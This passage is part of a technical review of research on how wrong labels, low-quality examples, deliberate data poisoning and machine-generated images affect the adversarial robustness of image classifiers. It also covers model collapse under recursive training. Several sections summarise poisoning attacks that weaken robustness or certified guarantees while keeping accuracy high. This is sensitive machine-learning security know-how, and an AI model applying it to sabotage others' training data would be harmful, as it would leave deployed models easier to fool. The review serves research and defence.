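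"Nearly as harmful" refers to the rate of wrong labels, not their number. For example, if a poisoner plants 500 wrong labels in a training set of 10,000, that might expose 80% of inputs. Paleka and Sanyal's formula guarantees with 95% probability that uniform noise at the same 5% rate will expose half as many inputs, at double the reach, once the training set has about 230,000 examples. That set would contain about 11,500 wrong labels, 23 times as many as the poisoner used. The calculation leaves out inputs that are vulnerable only because they lie close to another class.

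Sanyal and colleagues warn that someone could insert wrong labels into a dataset to make models vulnerable without lowering their test accuracy. Given the comparison above, an attacker who could insert enough wrong labels would not have to place them carefully. This applies only to poisoning with wrong labels, not to other attacks such as planting examples that teach the model a secret trigger.

Wrong labels can also do much less harm than uniform noise if they are concentrated on rare examples. Proposition 6 of Paleka and Sanyal concerns data in which half the inputs belong to a few common groups and the other half to very many rare ones. Each group is a short interval on a line, and all inputs have the same correct label.

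For example, suppose there are 10 common groups and a million rare ones, the intervals are 0.5 wide, and the attacker's reach is 0.1. The training set has 122,000 examples, of which 5% have wrong labels. If the noise is uniform, Theorem 2 guarantees that at least 12.5% of inputs are vulnerable. The true figure would be about 50%, because every stretch of a common group as long as the attacker's reach would contain about 60 wrong labels. If the same number of wrong labels, about 6,100, were all in the rare groups, each would expose at most 40% of a group that holds one two-millionth of the data, so together they would expose at most about 0.12% of inputs.

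As with the sphere, this is true of the best interpolating model, and training may well produce a worse one. The low average can also be misleading in security, because malware authors do not pick files at random. An author whose program belongs to a rare, mislabelled group may find it easy to evade the detector.

Paleka and Sanyal expect human errors to fall mostly on unusual examples, which annotators find hard to classify, and their measurements on relabelled CIFAR images support this. If they are right, experiments with uniform noise will tend to overestimate the effect of ordinary annotation mistakes.

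### Whether more data helps

Theorems 1 and 2 imply that, for a model that interpolates, collecting more data with the same share of wrong labels makes the guaranteed damage more certain, because it puts wrong labels within reach of more inputs.

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, found the same effect in models that predict a number instead of a class. Every training value in their setting is slightly wrong because it includes random noise added to the true value. They derived how fast the worst-case error under attack can fall as the training set grows, for the best possible method that fits the training values to within a chosen margin.

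Fitting the data does no harm if the margin is loose enough, but if it is tight, an attacker can move an input to whichever nearby training point has the largest error. Suppose inputs lie evenly between 0 and 1 and the attacker can move them by 0.001. With 1,000 training points, about two are within reach, and the larger of their errors is typically about one standard deviation. With 100,000 points, about 200 are within reach, and the largest error is typically about 2.9 standard deviations. Peng and Yang call this the "curse of sample size". In the worst case, with enough data, always predicting zero would withstand attack better than a close fit. Having more values in each input can soften the effect by spreading the training points further apart.

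In their simulations, two methods with the same ordinary error differed in how vulnerable they were to attack. One fitted a smooth curve to 80 noisy points, while the other used the same curve but altered it at the training points to come within 0.3 of every observed value. Without an attack, both had a median squared error of 0.072. When the attacker could move inputs by 0.05, the error rose to 0.158 for the smooth curve and 0.489 for the close fit.

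Too little data can also make a model easier to fool, even if every label is correct. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied two classes whose inputs follow bell-shaped distributions around opposite averages. They chose the spread so that a single example is enough to train a classifier with at most 1% error on unaltered inputs. To resist an attacker who can change every input value by up to ε, a classifier needs about √d times as many examples, where d is the number of input values. A simple averaging method succeeds with that many. No method can do much better, because with fewer than about ε²√d / log d examples, the error under attack is close to one half.

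A worked example shows why. Suppose each input has 10,000 values. Each value averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 4. A linear classifier trained on one example uses that example's values as its weights. For a new input of the positive class, the score averages 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 1,700, so it almost never has the wrong sign. But the weights are mostly noise, and their average size is 3.3. By Goodfellow and colleagues' formula, shifting every value by 0.5 moves the score by 0.5 × 3.3 × 10,000, or about 16,500, enough to fool the classifier nearly every time.

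Averaging 16 examples cancels much of the noise. The average size of a weight falls to about 1.2, the same attack moves the score by only about 5,800, and the classifier withstands it. Accuracy on unaltered inputs was already nearly perfect, so testing on them would not have shown the difference.

Schmidt and colleagues do not consider wrong labels, but the calculation extends to them. Suppose six of the 16 labels are wrong. Six correct examples cancel out the six wrong ones, which leaves the signal of four, while the random noise of all 16 remains. The resulting classifier is as good as one trained on a single correct example, so it is still almost perfect on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can fool it nearly every time. In general, n examples with a share η of wrong labels are worth about

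$$n\,(1 - 2\eta)^2$$

correct ones. At 5% noise this is a loss of 19%, and at 40% it is a loss of 96%.

The wrong labels do harm here by reducing the effective sample size, so more data repairs the damage. The attacker doesn't push an input onto a mislabelled example, since none is nearby. With 1,600 examples and the same proportion of wrong labels, the classifier is as good as one trained on 100 correct examples and resists the attack easily. By then its predictions also differ from the wrong labels in its training set, so it no longer interpolates.

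Other faults can also leave fewer useful examples, as when a synthetic dataset consists largely of near-copies. By the same reasoning, there may be a range in which the remaining data is enough for accuracy but not for robustness. Schmidt and colleagues found such a range with photographs of house numbers. As they enlarged the training set, clean accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did. However, they got their best robust accuracy with adversarial training, and a model trained without it may have little robustness to lose.

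The gap of √d is not universal either. Schmidt and colleagues also studied inputs whose values are all either +1 or −1. Rounding each value to the nearer of the two undoes any change smaller than 1, so a classifier that rounds first can be robust after training on a single example. Rounding would not protect a malware detector that records only which features a file has, because adding a feature changes that feature's value completely. *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (2020) describes a proof by Chen and colleagues that more data can widen the gap between how well adversarially trained models and ordinary ones perform on new inputs.

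### Models and faults outside the proofs

The theorems on interpolation don't apply to a model that leaves some wrong labels unfitted, perhaps because its developers stopped training early. Sanyal and colleagues show that wrong labels need not make such a model any easier to fool. In their Theorem 3, inputs lie close to whole numbers, and the correct label depends only on which whole number is nearest. A classifier that rounds its input first gives the same answer to all inputs near a given number, so it cannot fit the occasional wrong label among them. With enough data, its clean error and its adversarial risk are both zero for any attacker who can move inputs by less than a quarter. Another type of classifier can label individual points differently from their neighbours. It can fit the same noisy data perfectly and also have zero clean error, but every version that fits all the labels has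 an adversarial risk of at least 10%.

Ignoring wrong labels still takes data. By Sanyal and colleagues' bound, about 28 labels near one whole number are enough for a majority vote among them to be right with 95% probability when 5% are wrong. When 40% are wrong, the number rises to about 360.

The interpolation theorems also do not apply to examples that are blurred, outdated or machine-made but correctly labelled, because fitting them does not force the model to give a wrong answer anywhere. The theorems would cover the synthetic data that worries the TechRadar author only if the generator got labels wrong, for example by producing a cat when asked for a dog. Those errors would probably cluster in the kinds of image that the generator handles badly, so the results for uniform noise might not hold. Old malware collections could also contain wrong labels, such as a malicious program that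 nobody recognised at the time. But if the old samples are correctly labelled and attackers have since changed their methods, the model's problem is that it has never seen the new methods, and none of these proofs covers that.

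## Experiments with wrong labels, poor examples and poisoned images

The theorems show that a network which fits enough wrong labels becomes vulnerable, but for images they guarantee this only with impossibly large training sets. For training sets of ordinary size, researchers have to test this by training networks on faulty images and attacking them.

### Memorised wrong labels

Sanyal and colleagues began with a simple task based on two MNIST images, one 0 and one 1. They made 4,000 training examples by copying one or the other and adding random noise to the pixels. They then flipped some of the labels, trained a small network, and attacked it with 400 steps of PGD that could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the brightness range.

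The flipped labels did more harm when the copies differed more from one another. With weak pixel noise, all the 0s were nearly identical, so the network could not learn a different answer for the few with flipped labels. Its error stayed low with or without an attack. With stronger pixel noise, the network could tell the copies apart and memorised every label, right or wrong. Its error on new images then rose, and it rose more under attack.

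When the pixel noise had a variance of 1, the network made almost no mistakes on unaltered images over a range of flip rates at which its error under attack had jumped. Nearly all of the errors under attack were boundary errors, so in this task wrong labels made the network easier to fool without making it noticeably less accurate.

The group repeated the experiment on the full MNIST dataset with a larger network and 20 steps of PGD. This time they replaced a share of the labels with random ones, about a tenth of which would have been right by chance. As that share grew, error under attack again rose steeply, while error on unaltered digits rose much more slowly. However, Croce and Hein showed that PGD can fail against a very confident network. If the network trained on correct labels was the more confident one, it may have been less robust than it appeared.

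Later results from the same group, which Paleka and Sanyal reprint, show a similar pattern in photographs. A network trained on CIFAR-10 with about 10% of its labels wrong misclassified 80% of test images when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.4% of the brightness range, or about one step on the scale of 0 to 255. When the attacker could change each pixel by only a quarter as much, the error rate reached 80% with about 70% of the labels wrong. With that many wrong labels, the network would probably have made many of these errors without an attack.

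If the mechanism in the proofs is responsible, adversarial examples should lie near mislabelled training examples. Sanyal and colleagues checked this in the two-image task by plotting the network's internal representations of the images. Most of the attacked 0s that the network misclassified as 1s lay close to training 0s with flipped labels, and the same was true of attacked 1s. This is consistent with the mechanism, but the plot shows distances inside the network, not between the images themselves, so it does not prove that the attack moved an image's pixels towards those of a mislabelled one.

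The network also took longer to fit the flipped labels than the correct ones. After 20 iterations, it classified the correctly labelled images well but had not yet fitted the flipped labels. After 160 iterations on the same data, it had fitted all the labels, and PGD found far more adversarial examples. Stopping training early can therefore avoid some of the damage, even if the developer doesn't know which labels are wrong.

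### Mistakes made by people

Annotators do not make mistakes at random, so Paleka and Sanyal tested whether human labelling errors affect a model's vulnerability to attack differently from random ones. They used versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 that people had relabelled for an earlier study. About 9% of the new CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, even after a majority vote among three annotators, as were about 40% of the new CIFAR-100 labels. For each dataset, they trained one ResNet34 (a mid-sized image network) on the original labels, one on the human labels, and one on labels with uniform noise at the same rate as the human mistakes. They trained each network until it fitted every label, then attacked it with PGD at a range of strengths.

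On both datasets, uniform noise raised adversarial risk more than human noise did. On CIFAR-10, the network trained on human labels, with a realistic 9% of mistakes, was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels.

This fits Paleka and Sanyal's view that people mostly mislabel unusual images, where wrong labels do less harm. They support it with memorisation scores, which measure how much worse a model does on an image if that image is missing from its training set. A high score means nothing else in the training set is much like that image. In CIFAR-10, the images that annotators mislabelled had higher scores on average than the rest.

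The difference may have other causes. People probably confuse classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, whereas uniform noise labels a cat "truck" as often as "dog". A cat labelled as a dog may disturb the network less because the boundary between those classes was already nearby. Uniform noise may also have raised adversarial risk partly by making the network less accurate. The experiment used only one noise rate for each dataset, so it cannot show how common human mistakes must be before they matter.

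### Wrong labels under adversarial training

Ordinary networks have no robustness at the attack strength researchers normally use, so bad data can't make them less robust. In *Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?*, Tao, Feng and colleagues (2022) trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on unmodified CIFAR-10. It classified 94.23% of unaltered test images correctly, but none under a 20-step PGD attack with an ε of 8. Researchers can therefore see any effect of bad data on ordinary models only under weaker attacks, like those in the CIFAR-10 results above. To study the effect at the usual strength, they need adversarially trained models.

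Adversarial training leaves some wrong labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of the MNIST training images. An ordinary network fitted every label, but an adversarially trained one failed to fit 997, of which 994 were among the randomised ones.

It still fitted most of the wrong labels, though. Fifteen per cent of the MNIST training set is at least 7,500 images, and about nine-tenths of the random labels would have been wrong, so the 994 were at most about 15% of the wrong labels. Adversarial training gave only a little protection against memorising them.

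Adversarially trained networks also fail to fit many correct labels on CIFAR-10. Sanyal and colleagues' ordinary ResNet-50 classified 99.98% of its training images correctly, but the two they trained adversarially, with an ε of 0.25 and 1, classified only 97.23% and 86.03% correctly. Far fewer than 14% of CIFAR-10 labels are wrong, so most of the images that the last network misclassified must have been correctly labelled but hard to learn.

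### Poor examples

Such hard images are the subject of Dong, Liu and Shang (2021), in *Data Quality Matters For Adversarial Training*. They scored each training image by how often a network classified the attacked version of it correctly in the course of adversarial training:

$$\text{learning stability} = \frac{\text{passes in which the attacked image is classified correctly}}{\text{all passes through the training set}}$$

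Dong and colleagues called low-scoring images low-quality. Many of these images were ambiguous, and some did not match their labels well, but after inspecting them the researchers concluded that the problem was not simply wrong labels.

Dong and colleagues divided CIFAR-10 into a higher-quality and a lower-quality half, with the same number of images from each class in both. Ordinary training on the lower-quality half gave the higher clean accuracy, but adversarial training produced a more robust network from the higher-quality half.

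They then removed progressively more images, starting with the worst, and retrained the network adversarially from scratch each time. They could discard 40% of CIFAR-10, 60% of CIFAR-100 and 50% of Tiny-ImageNet (a reduced version of ImageNet) before robust accuracy under AutoAttack fell by one percentage point. Removing the same number of images at random lowered robust accuracy quickly. On CIFAR-10, dropping only the very worst images made the network more robust than one trained on the full set, although it lowered clean accuracy somewhat.

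Testing with a different attack could have reversed this conclusion. Under PGD, even with 1,000 steps, a network trained on all of CIFAR-10 scored about two percentage points higher than one trained without the worst 20%. Under AutoAttack, that advantage disappeared and may have reversed. Dong and colleagues found a larger discrepancy between the two attacks with GAIRAT, a published training method that they say gives extra weight to low-quality images. GAIRAT appeared to raise robust accuracy from 52.1% to 59.5% under ten steps of PGD, but lowered it from 48.1% to 32.3% under AutoAttack.

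Images count as low quality in this study if adversarial training handles them badly, so it is less surprising that adversarial training does better without them. Removing the worst 20% helped small networks most, helped less as the networks grew, and eventually made a large one less robust. Some "poor" examples may therefore be useful ones that a small network has no room to learn. No one had blurred or otherwise damaged these images, so the study does not show what effect such damage would have.

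### Label noise that helps

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *NoiLIn*, found that wrong labels can even make an adversarially trained network more robust. They were trying to prevent robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy reaches a peak partway through adversarial training and then declines. (Dong and colleagues blame low-quality images for this as well, and saw it disappear once they had removed enough of them.)

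NoiLIn starts with a correctly labelled training set and flips a new random selection of labels before each pass through the data. In the version for standard adversarial training, the share of labels flipped starts at 5%. Whenever robust accuracy on a separate set of images falls, the method increases that share by a tenth of its current value, up to a limit of 60%.

In a large network trained on CIFAR-10 without this noise, accuracy under AutoAttack peaked at 51.1% and ended at 45.3%. With the noise, it peaked at 52.5% and ended at 50.6%. Clean accuracy ended slightly lower with the noise, at 86.4% instead of 87.1%. Most of the benefit came from preventing the late decline. A developer who kept the best version from the run without noise would have had robust accuracy only 1.4 percentage points lower than that of the best version with noise.

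The effect of wrong labels also depends on where they are used. Adversarial training uses each label twice, first to build the attack on the image and then to correct the network's answer. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues used wrong labels only to build the attacks, clean accuracy rose and robustness fell. PGD moves an image away from its labelled class, so a picture of a cat labelled "truck" will look less like a truck to the network and may become a clearer cat. The network then trains on easy images instead of adversarial ones. Wrong labels reduced robust overfitting when they were used only to correct the answer, or at both stages for the same images.

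These results don't necessarily contradict those of Sanyal and colleagues, because a network learns different things from the two kinds of label noise. In Sanyal and colleagues' experiments, a mislabelled image kept the same wrong label throughout training, so the network could memorise it. In NoiLIn, the label changes from pass to pass. Even at 60% noise, a CIFAR-10 image has its correct label in about 40% of passes and each of the nine wrong labels in fewer than 7%, so the correct label is still the best guess and the network has no single wrong label to memorise.

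A comparison with label smoothing supports this explanation. Label smoothing replaces each label with a fixed mixture, for example 90% "cat" and 10% spread over the other classes. This mixture resembles the average of NoiLIn's changing labels. A ResNet-18 had 43.3% accuracy under AutoAttack at the end of standard adversarial training. Three versions of label smoothing raised this to between 43.4% and 45.2%, and NoiLIn raised it to 47.9%. But Zhang, Xu and colleagues admit they cannot fully explain why the noise helps.

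Fixed wrong labels do appear to harm adversarial training. The paper cites Alayrac and colleagues (2019), who found that these labels lowered both clean and robust accuracy, but lowered robust accuracy less. If clean accuracy fell by more percentage points, boundary error (the gap between the two) would have shrunk even though the network made more mistakes in total.

Removing difficult images, adding changing label noise and stopping training early all discourage a network from memorising its hardest examples, which may be why all three can improve robustness. But the methods are not interchangeable. Dong and colleagues found that removing the worst images made their largest network less robust, while Zhang, Xu and colleagues obtained small gains from label noise in networks of the same design and size.

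### Poisoning one class to weaken a guarantee

Unlike the researchers discussed so far, Mehra, Kailkhura and colleagues (2020) chose faults in the training data to make models fragile. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?*, they targeted models with a mathematical guarantee of robustness.

The guarantee comes from randomised smoothing. Instead of classifying an image once, the defender classifies many copies of it, each with different random noise, and takes the most common answer. A small change to the image can shift only a limited share of these votes, so a clear majority guarantees that the answer will stay the same within a certain distance, the certified radius:

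$$r = \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big)$$

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A and p_B are the vote shares of the leading class and the runner-up, and Φ⁻¹ converts a share into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. If σ is 0.25, the radius is 0.32 for a vote of 90% to 10% and 0.06 for a vote of 60% to 40%.

Mehra and colleagues poisoned training data to shrink the radius for one class, the ships in CIFAR-10. They changed the training images of ships by at most 3% of the brightness range per pixel and left the labels correct. To choose the changes, they repeatedly estimated how a network trained on the altered images would turn out and adjusted the images to reduce its average radius on ships. They then trained networks from scratch on the poisoned data with three methods designed for randomised smoothing. The simplest adds random noise to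 the training images, MACER trains the network to enlarge the radius directly, and SmoothAdv uses adversarial training.

With σ at 0.25, the results for unaltered test images of ships were as follows:

| Training method | Ships classified correctly | Average radius, all ships | Average radius, correctly classified ships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 86% → 27% | 0.52 → 0.06 | 0.61 → 0.22 |
| MACER | 84% → 72% | 0.59 → 0.38 | 0.71 → 0.52 |
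| SmoothAdv | 79% → 56% | 0.50 → 0.27 | 0.64 → 0.49 |

Mehra and colleagues report the first average, which counts misclassified images as having a radius of zero, so it mixes lost accuracy with lost robustness. The last column divides that average by the share of ships classified correctly. By that measure, the poisoning still cut the radius by about a quarter for MACER and SmoothAdv and by almost two-thirds for random noise. The true loss may be greater, because the ships a poisoned network still classifies correctly are probably the easiest ones.

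A certified radius is only a guaranteed minimum, so a smaller one does not prove that real attacks have become easier. Mehra and colleagues therefore also attacked the networks trained with random noise. With σ at 0.25, the average change PGD needed to fool them on ships fell from 1.75 to 0.13. Part of this fall could again reflect lost accuracy if the average includes ships the networks already misclassified.

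For comparison, they also gave the ships a faint watermark, limited to the same maximum change per pixel. With random-noise training, this reduced the average radius from 0.52 to 0.47, far less than the poisoning did. On MNIST, the watermark had almost no effect. The poisoning did its damage through the careful design of the changes, not their size, so accidental flaws of similar size would probably do much less harm.

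Poisons designed to ruin accuracy were also poor at this task. One such poison cut an ordinary network's accuracy on ships from 93% to below 1%, but it cut the accuracy of a network trained with random noise only from 89% to 88%. The poisons that Mehra and colleagues designed to shrink the radius worked even when the poisoner assumed one of the three training methods and the victim used another.

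### Poisoning that raises accuracy and lowers robustness

Tao and colleagues poisoned training images in a way that made networks both more accurate and easier to fool. They left every label correct and changed each pixel by at most 8 on the scale of 0 to 255. The changes make each image easier to classify by strengthening faint patterns that are associated with the correct class but that an attacker can easily reverse.

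The weak features in Tsipras and colleagues' invented task show how this defeats adversarial training. Each feature averaged 0.03, and an attacker who could shift it by 0.06 turned that average into −0.03. Normally, the network learns to ignore such a feature during adversarial training. But if a poisoner raises the average in the training data to 0.09, the simulated attacker can lower it only to 0.03, so the feature still seems reliable and the network learns to use it. In real inputs the average is still 0.03, and a real attacker can turn it into −0.03.

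Poisoning in the opposite direction fails. If the poisoner lowers the feature's average to −0.03, the simulated attacker can move it anywhere between −0.09 and 0.03. That range includes zero, where the feature carries no information, so the network still learns to ignore the feature during adversarial training.

Tao and colleagues tested their poison on CIFAR-10 with an adversarially trained ResNet-18 and compared it with several older poisons meant to reduce accuracy. The table includes the older poison that most harmed ordinary training, cutting clean accuracy from 94% to 9%. The attack success rates are calculated from the two accuracies in the table.

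| Training data and defence | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 82.2% | 47.0% | 43% |
| Poison meant to reduce accuracy | 77.4% | 46.1% | 40% |
| Poison meant to reduce robustness | 88.1% | 35.4% | 60% |
| Same poison, stronger adversarial training | 80.0% | 48.6% | 39% |

The poison meant to reduce accuracy made the network less accurate but, if anything, slightly harder to fool. Tao and colleagues' own poison made the network more accurate on clean images but easier to fool, so a developer who checked only clean accuracy would have thought the poisoned images were better training data than the originals. Clean accuracy also rose and accuracy under AutoAttack fell on CIFAR-100, Tiny-ImageNet and a set of house-number photographs. The poison also worked on five other network designs, although Tao and colleagues had prepared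 it using only a ResNet-18.

As the last row of the table shows, adversarial training with an ε of 14 instead of 8 restored the lost robustness but lowered clean accuracy. In the example above, a simulated attacker who could shift each feature by 0.09 would cancel the poisoned signal completely. Tao and colleagues prove that, for any data, it is enough to train against an attacker who can make changes twice as large as the poisoner's.

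In these tests the poisoner had altered every training image. The effect weakened quickly when Tao and colleagues left some images unaltered:

| Share of training images altered | Accuracy under 20 steps of PGD |
|---|---|
| 100% | 37.6% |
| 90% | 41.5% |
| 60% | 47.0% |
| 20% | 50.6% |
| None | 50.6% |

An attacker who added a few altered pictures to a large dataset would therefore achieve nothing with this method. It suits someone who controls the whole dataset. Tao and colleagues give the example of an organisation that must release its data for review but does not want competitors to build robust models from it.

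## Experiments with machine-generated training data

The TechRadar author was worried about synthetic data, which has different faults from the data in the previous experiments. A generative model may produce images that are too alike, contain odd artefacts or leave out unusual cases, even though nobody intended these faults. In experiments, classifiers trained only on synthetic images were easier to fool than similar ones trained on real images. But adding synthetic images to real ones in adversarial training has made classifiers much harder to fool.

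### Classifiers trained only on synthetic images

In *Is Synthetic Data all We Need?*, Singh, Navaratnam and colleagues (2024) attacked ImageNet classifiers that other researchers had trained only on synthetic images, and compared them with classifiers trained on real photographs. The synthetic images came from Stable Diffusion, which turns written descriptions into pictures. The descriptions for SynResNet50 combined an ImageNet class name with a broader category and a location. SynViT-B, a transformer, learned from images made from class names alone. SynCLR first learned without class labels, from images whose descriptions a language model had helped write. SynCLIP, a vision-language model, learned to match images to their descriptions.

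The attacks were FGSM and 20-step PGD, with an ε of 1 on the 0–255 pixel scale. A limit this low suits ordinary networks, which classify almost nothing correctly at the usual limit of 8. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from the two accuracies.

| Model | Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Correct answers lost | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
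| ResNet50 | 1.2 million real | 80.12% | 16.71% | 63.4 points | 79% |
| SynResNet50 | 1.2 million synthetic | 42.89% | 1.27% | 41.6 points | 97% |
| ViT-B | 1.2 million real | 76.78% | 20.45% | 56.3 points | 73% |
| SynViT-B | 16 million synthetic | 50.96% | 5.06% | 45.9 points | 90% |
| MOCOv3 | 1.2 million real | 76.66% | 9.11% | 67.6 points | 88% |
| SynCLR | 600 million synthetic | 80.46% | 6.18% | 74.3 points | 92% |
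| CLIP | 400 million real | 68.27% | 6.31% | 62.0 points | 91% |
| SynCLIP | 371 million synthetic | 55.11% | 2.02% | 53.1 points | 96% |
| MAE | 1.2 million real | 67.59% | 1.34% | 66.3 points | 98% |

Each synthetic model had a higher attack success rate than the real-image model listed above it. PGD overturned 97% of SynResNet50's correct answers, against 79% of ResNet50's. But SynResNet50's accuracy fell by fewer percentage points (41.6 against 63.4), because it had far fewer correct answers before the attack. SynViT-B and SynCLIP also lost fewer points than their real-image counterparts.

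SynCLR was more accurate than MOCOv3 but still easier to fool, so lost accuracy cannot be the whole explanation. However, SynCLR also learned from real data, because Singh and colleagues trained its final layer on labelled ImageNet photographs, as they did for the other models that had learned without labels.

Other differences between the models could also account for much of the gap. SynCLR learned from 500 times as many images as MOCOv3, using a different method. ResNet50 and SynResNet50 have the same design and learned from the same number of images, but Singh and colleagues used pretrained versions of both, and the training recipes may have differed. Hesse and colleagues' comparison showed that changing the training recipe alone can make a model much harder to fool.

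The training objective matters too. MAE learned from real photographs and was the easiest model to fool. Under PGD, it kept 2% of its correct answers, while SynCLR kept 8% and DINOv2, which like MAE learned from real images without labels, kept 22%. MAE's results also fail one of the checks for a faulty test, because the model scored higher against 20-step PGD (1.34%) than against single-step FGSM (0.67%). PGD must have missed some adversarial examples for MAE, and nobody ran AutoAttack on any of these models.

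A second set of results from Singh and colleagues is better controlled. It covers vision-language models that one earlier study trained on equal numbers of real, synthetic or mixed images.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Share of accuracy kept under FGSM |
|---|---|---|
| 64 million real | 55% | 9% |
| 371 million real | 66% | 12% |
| 64 million synthetic | 47% | 5% |
| 371 million synthetic | 55% | 4% |
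| 371 million mixed | 66% | 12% |

The model trained on 371 million synthetic images was exactly as accurate as the one trained on 64 million real images, but it kept less than half as much of its accuracy under attack. This is the most direct evidence that synthetic data can make a model easier to fool as well as less accurate. However, the test used only FGSM, a simple one-step attack, under which the model trained on synthetic images classified roughly 2% of all test images correctly and the one trained on real images roughly 5%.

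Adding more synthetic images raised accuracy by eight points but did not improve robustness, whereas the mixed set did as well as the real one. Since including synthetic images did no harm, the problem seems to be something they lack.

Singh and colleagues suggest that synthetic training data lacks the blurred, noisy and compressed images found among real photographs, because Stable Diffusion rarely produces them. The models trained on synthetic data were much worse at handling such flaws. SynResNet50 kept 34% of its accuracy on corrupted images, while ResNet50 kept 66%. This may not explain how models respond to deliberate attacks, because Hesse and colleagues' 600-pass recipe made models harder to attack but far worse at handling corrupted images.

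### Generated images in adversarial training

Schmidt and colleagues had shown that a robust model can need many more examples than an accurate one. Collecting them is often impractical, so Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, manufactured them. They first trained an ordinary classifier and a generative model on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. They then drew new images from the generator and had the classifier label them. Finally, they trained a new network adversarially on both sets:

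$$\min_{\theta} \; \alpha \, \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big] + (1-\alpha)\, \mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta} L(\theta, x+\delta, f(x))\Big]$$

Here f(x) is the label that the ordinary classifier gives to a generated image, and α sets the weight of the real images. The classifier is easy to fool, but that does not matter much because it labels the images before anyone attacks them.

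Generated images can help even though the generator has seen only the original 50,000 images. Adversarial training needs a network to give the same answer everywhere within ε of each image, and a network can learn to do this around the training images without doing it around new ones. Generated images add many more points at which to train for this. According to Gowal and colleagues, they should help if the classifier labels realistic images correctly, the generator rarely produces images that happen to fool the classifier, and the generator has some chance of producing any realistic image.

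Gowal and colleagues tested whether generated images have to look good to improve robustness. They fitted a bell-shaped distribution to the pixels of each CIFAR-10 class and drew a million images from it. The images were extremely blurry but varied. Mixing them with real images raised robust accuracy by up to 0.93 percentage points. The best mixture was 80% real, and robust accuracy fell once the real share dropped below half. Clearly degraded data can therefore make a network slightly harder to fool, provided enough good data remains.

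Realistic images helped far more. Gowal and colleagues used images from a diffusion model, which produces an image by removing noise step by step, and reached a robust accuracy of 66.1% on CIFAR-10. The previous best was 57.1% without additional real images and 65.9% with them.

Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, replaced the generator with a newer one. People cannot tell the two generators' images apart, but the newer one's statistics are closer to those of real images. Only a fifth to three-tenths of the images in each CIFAR-10 training batch were real. The table compares networks of one large design under AutoAttack with an ε of 8:

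| Generated images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% | 28.2% | 33.0% |
| 100 million, older generator | 88.7% | 66.1% | 22.6% | 25.5% |
| 1 million, newer generator | 92.0% | 65.5% | 26.4% | 28.7% |
| 5 million, newer generator | 92.6% | 67.9% | 24.7% | 26.6% |
| 50 million, newer generator | 93.3% | 70.7% | 22.6% | 24.2% |

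The last two columns separate two effects that robust accuracy combines. Generated images clearly made the network harder to fool, and adding more of them helped further. The better generator mainly reduced mistakes on clean images. Between the second row and the last, clean and robust accuracy both rose by about 4.5 points, while boundary error did not change.

A smaller network showed the same pattern in a comparison using a million images from each generator. Switching from the older generator to the newer one raised clean accuracy from 87.3% to 91.4% and robust accuracy from 60.7% to 64.0%, while the attack success rate stayed at about 30%. If image quality fell back to the older generator's level, the main effect would probably be lower accuracy.

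These figures somewhat understate the newer generator's benefit, because the additional images the network now gets right are probably harder to defend. The networks with more generated images also trained for longer, but longer training alone would not have replaced the extra images, because it usually leads to robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues found that images from the newer generator eliminated this problem.

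The data used to train the generator can greatly affect the classifier's robustness. On Tiny-ImageNet, adding a million images from a generator trained only on that dataset raised robust accuracy from 21.6% to 23.4%, while adding a million from a generator trained on the full ImageNet raised it to 31.3%. The second generator's images carried information from real photographs that were not in the classifier's training set.

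Wang and colleagues' 70.7% was the highest robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 in early 2023 but is no longer the record. Later that year, *Robust Classification via a Single Diffusion Model* (2023) reported 75.7% on a selected subset of the test images, 4.8 points above Wang and colleagues' method. It used the diffusion model as the classifier instead of as a source of training images.

These gains are consistent with Singh and colleagues' results. Singh's synthetic models were trained only on generated images, without adversarial training, whereas Gowal's and Wang's groups added generated images to real ones. In both lines of work, a mixture of real and generated images did at least as well as real images alone.

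### How model collapse removes rare cases

The generators in these experiments were good and had learned from real images or the web, but the TechRadar author worries about what happens when each generator learns from the previous one. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes two stages of model collapse. Early on, a model loses information about rare cases. Later, its output barely resembles the original data and often varies much less.

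They trace this to three kinds of error: each dataset is a finite sample, a model may be unable to represent the true distribution, and training is imperfect. The first is enough by itself. Suppose a model learns from M examples and reproduces their proportions perfectly. A kind of input with probability q is missing from the sample with probability

$$(1-q)^M$$

A sample of 1,000 examples has a 37% chance of missing a kind of input that makes up one in 1,000. If the next model learns only from a sample that missed it, neither that model nor any later one can produce that kind. If each new sample of 1,000 replaces the one before, about 84% of such rare kinds have vanished by the tenth sample. By then, the chance that two random examples are of different kinds, a simple measure of overall diversity, has fallen by only about 1%, so a developer who checked only that measure could easily miss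 the loss.

Eventually only one kind of input remains. Shumailov and colleagues show that each kind's chance of being the one left equals its original share, so a kind that makes up one in 1,000 of the original inputs has a 99.9% chance of disappearing. They also prove that if each generation fits a bell curve to a fixed number of samples from the last, the curve's spread shrinks to zero. This can take many generations. In *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training*, Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) found that forgetting is slow in simple distributions like these when the samples are large.

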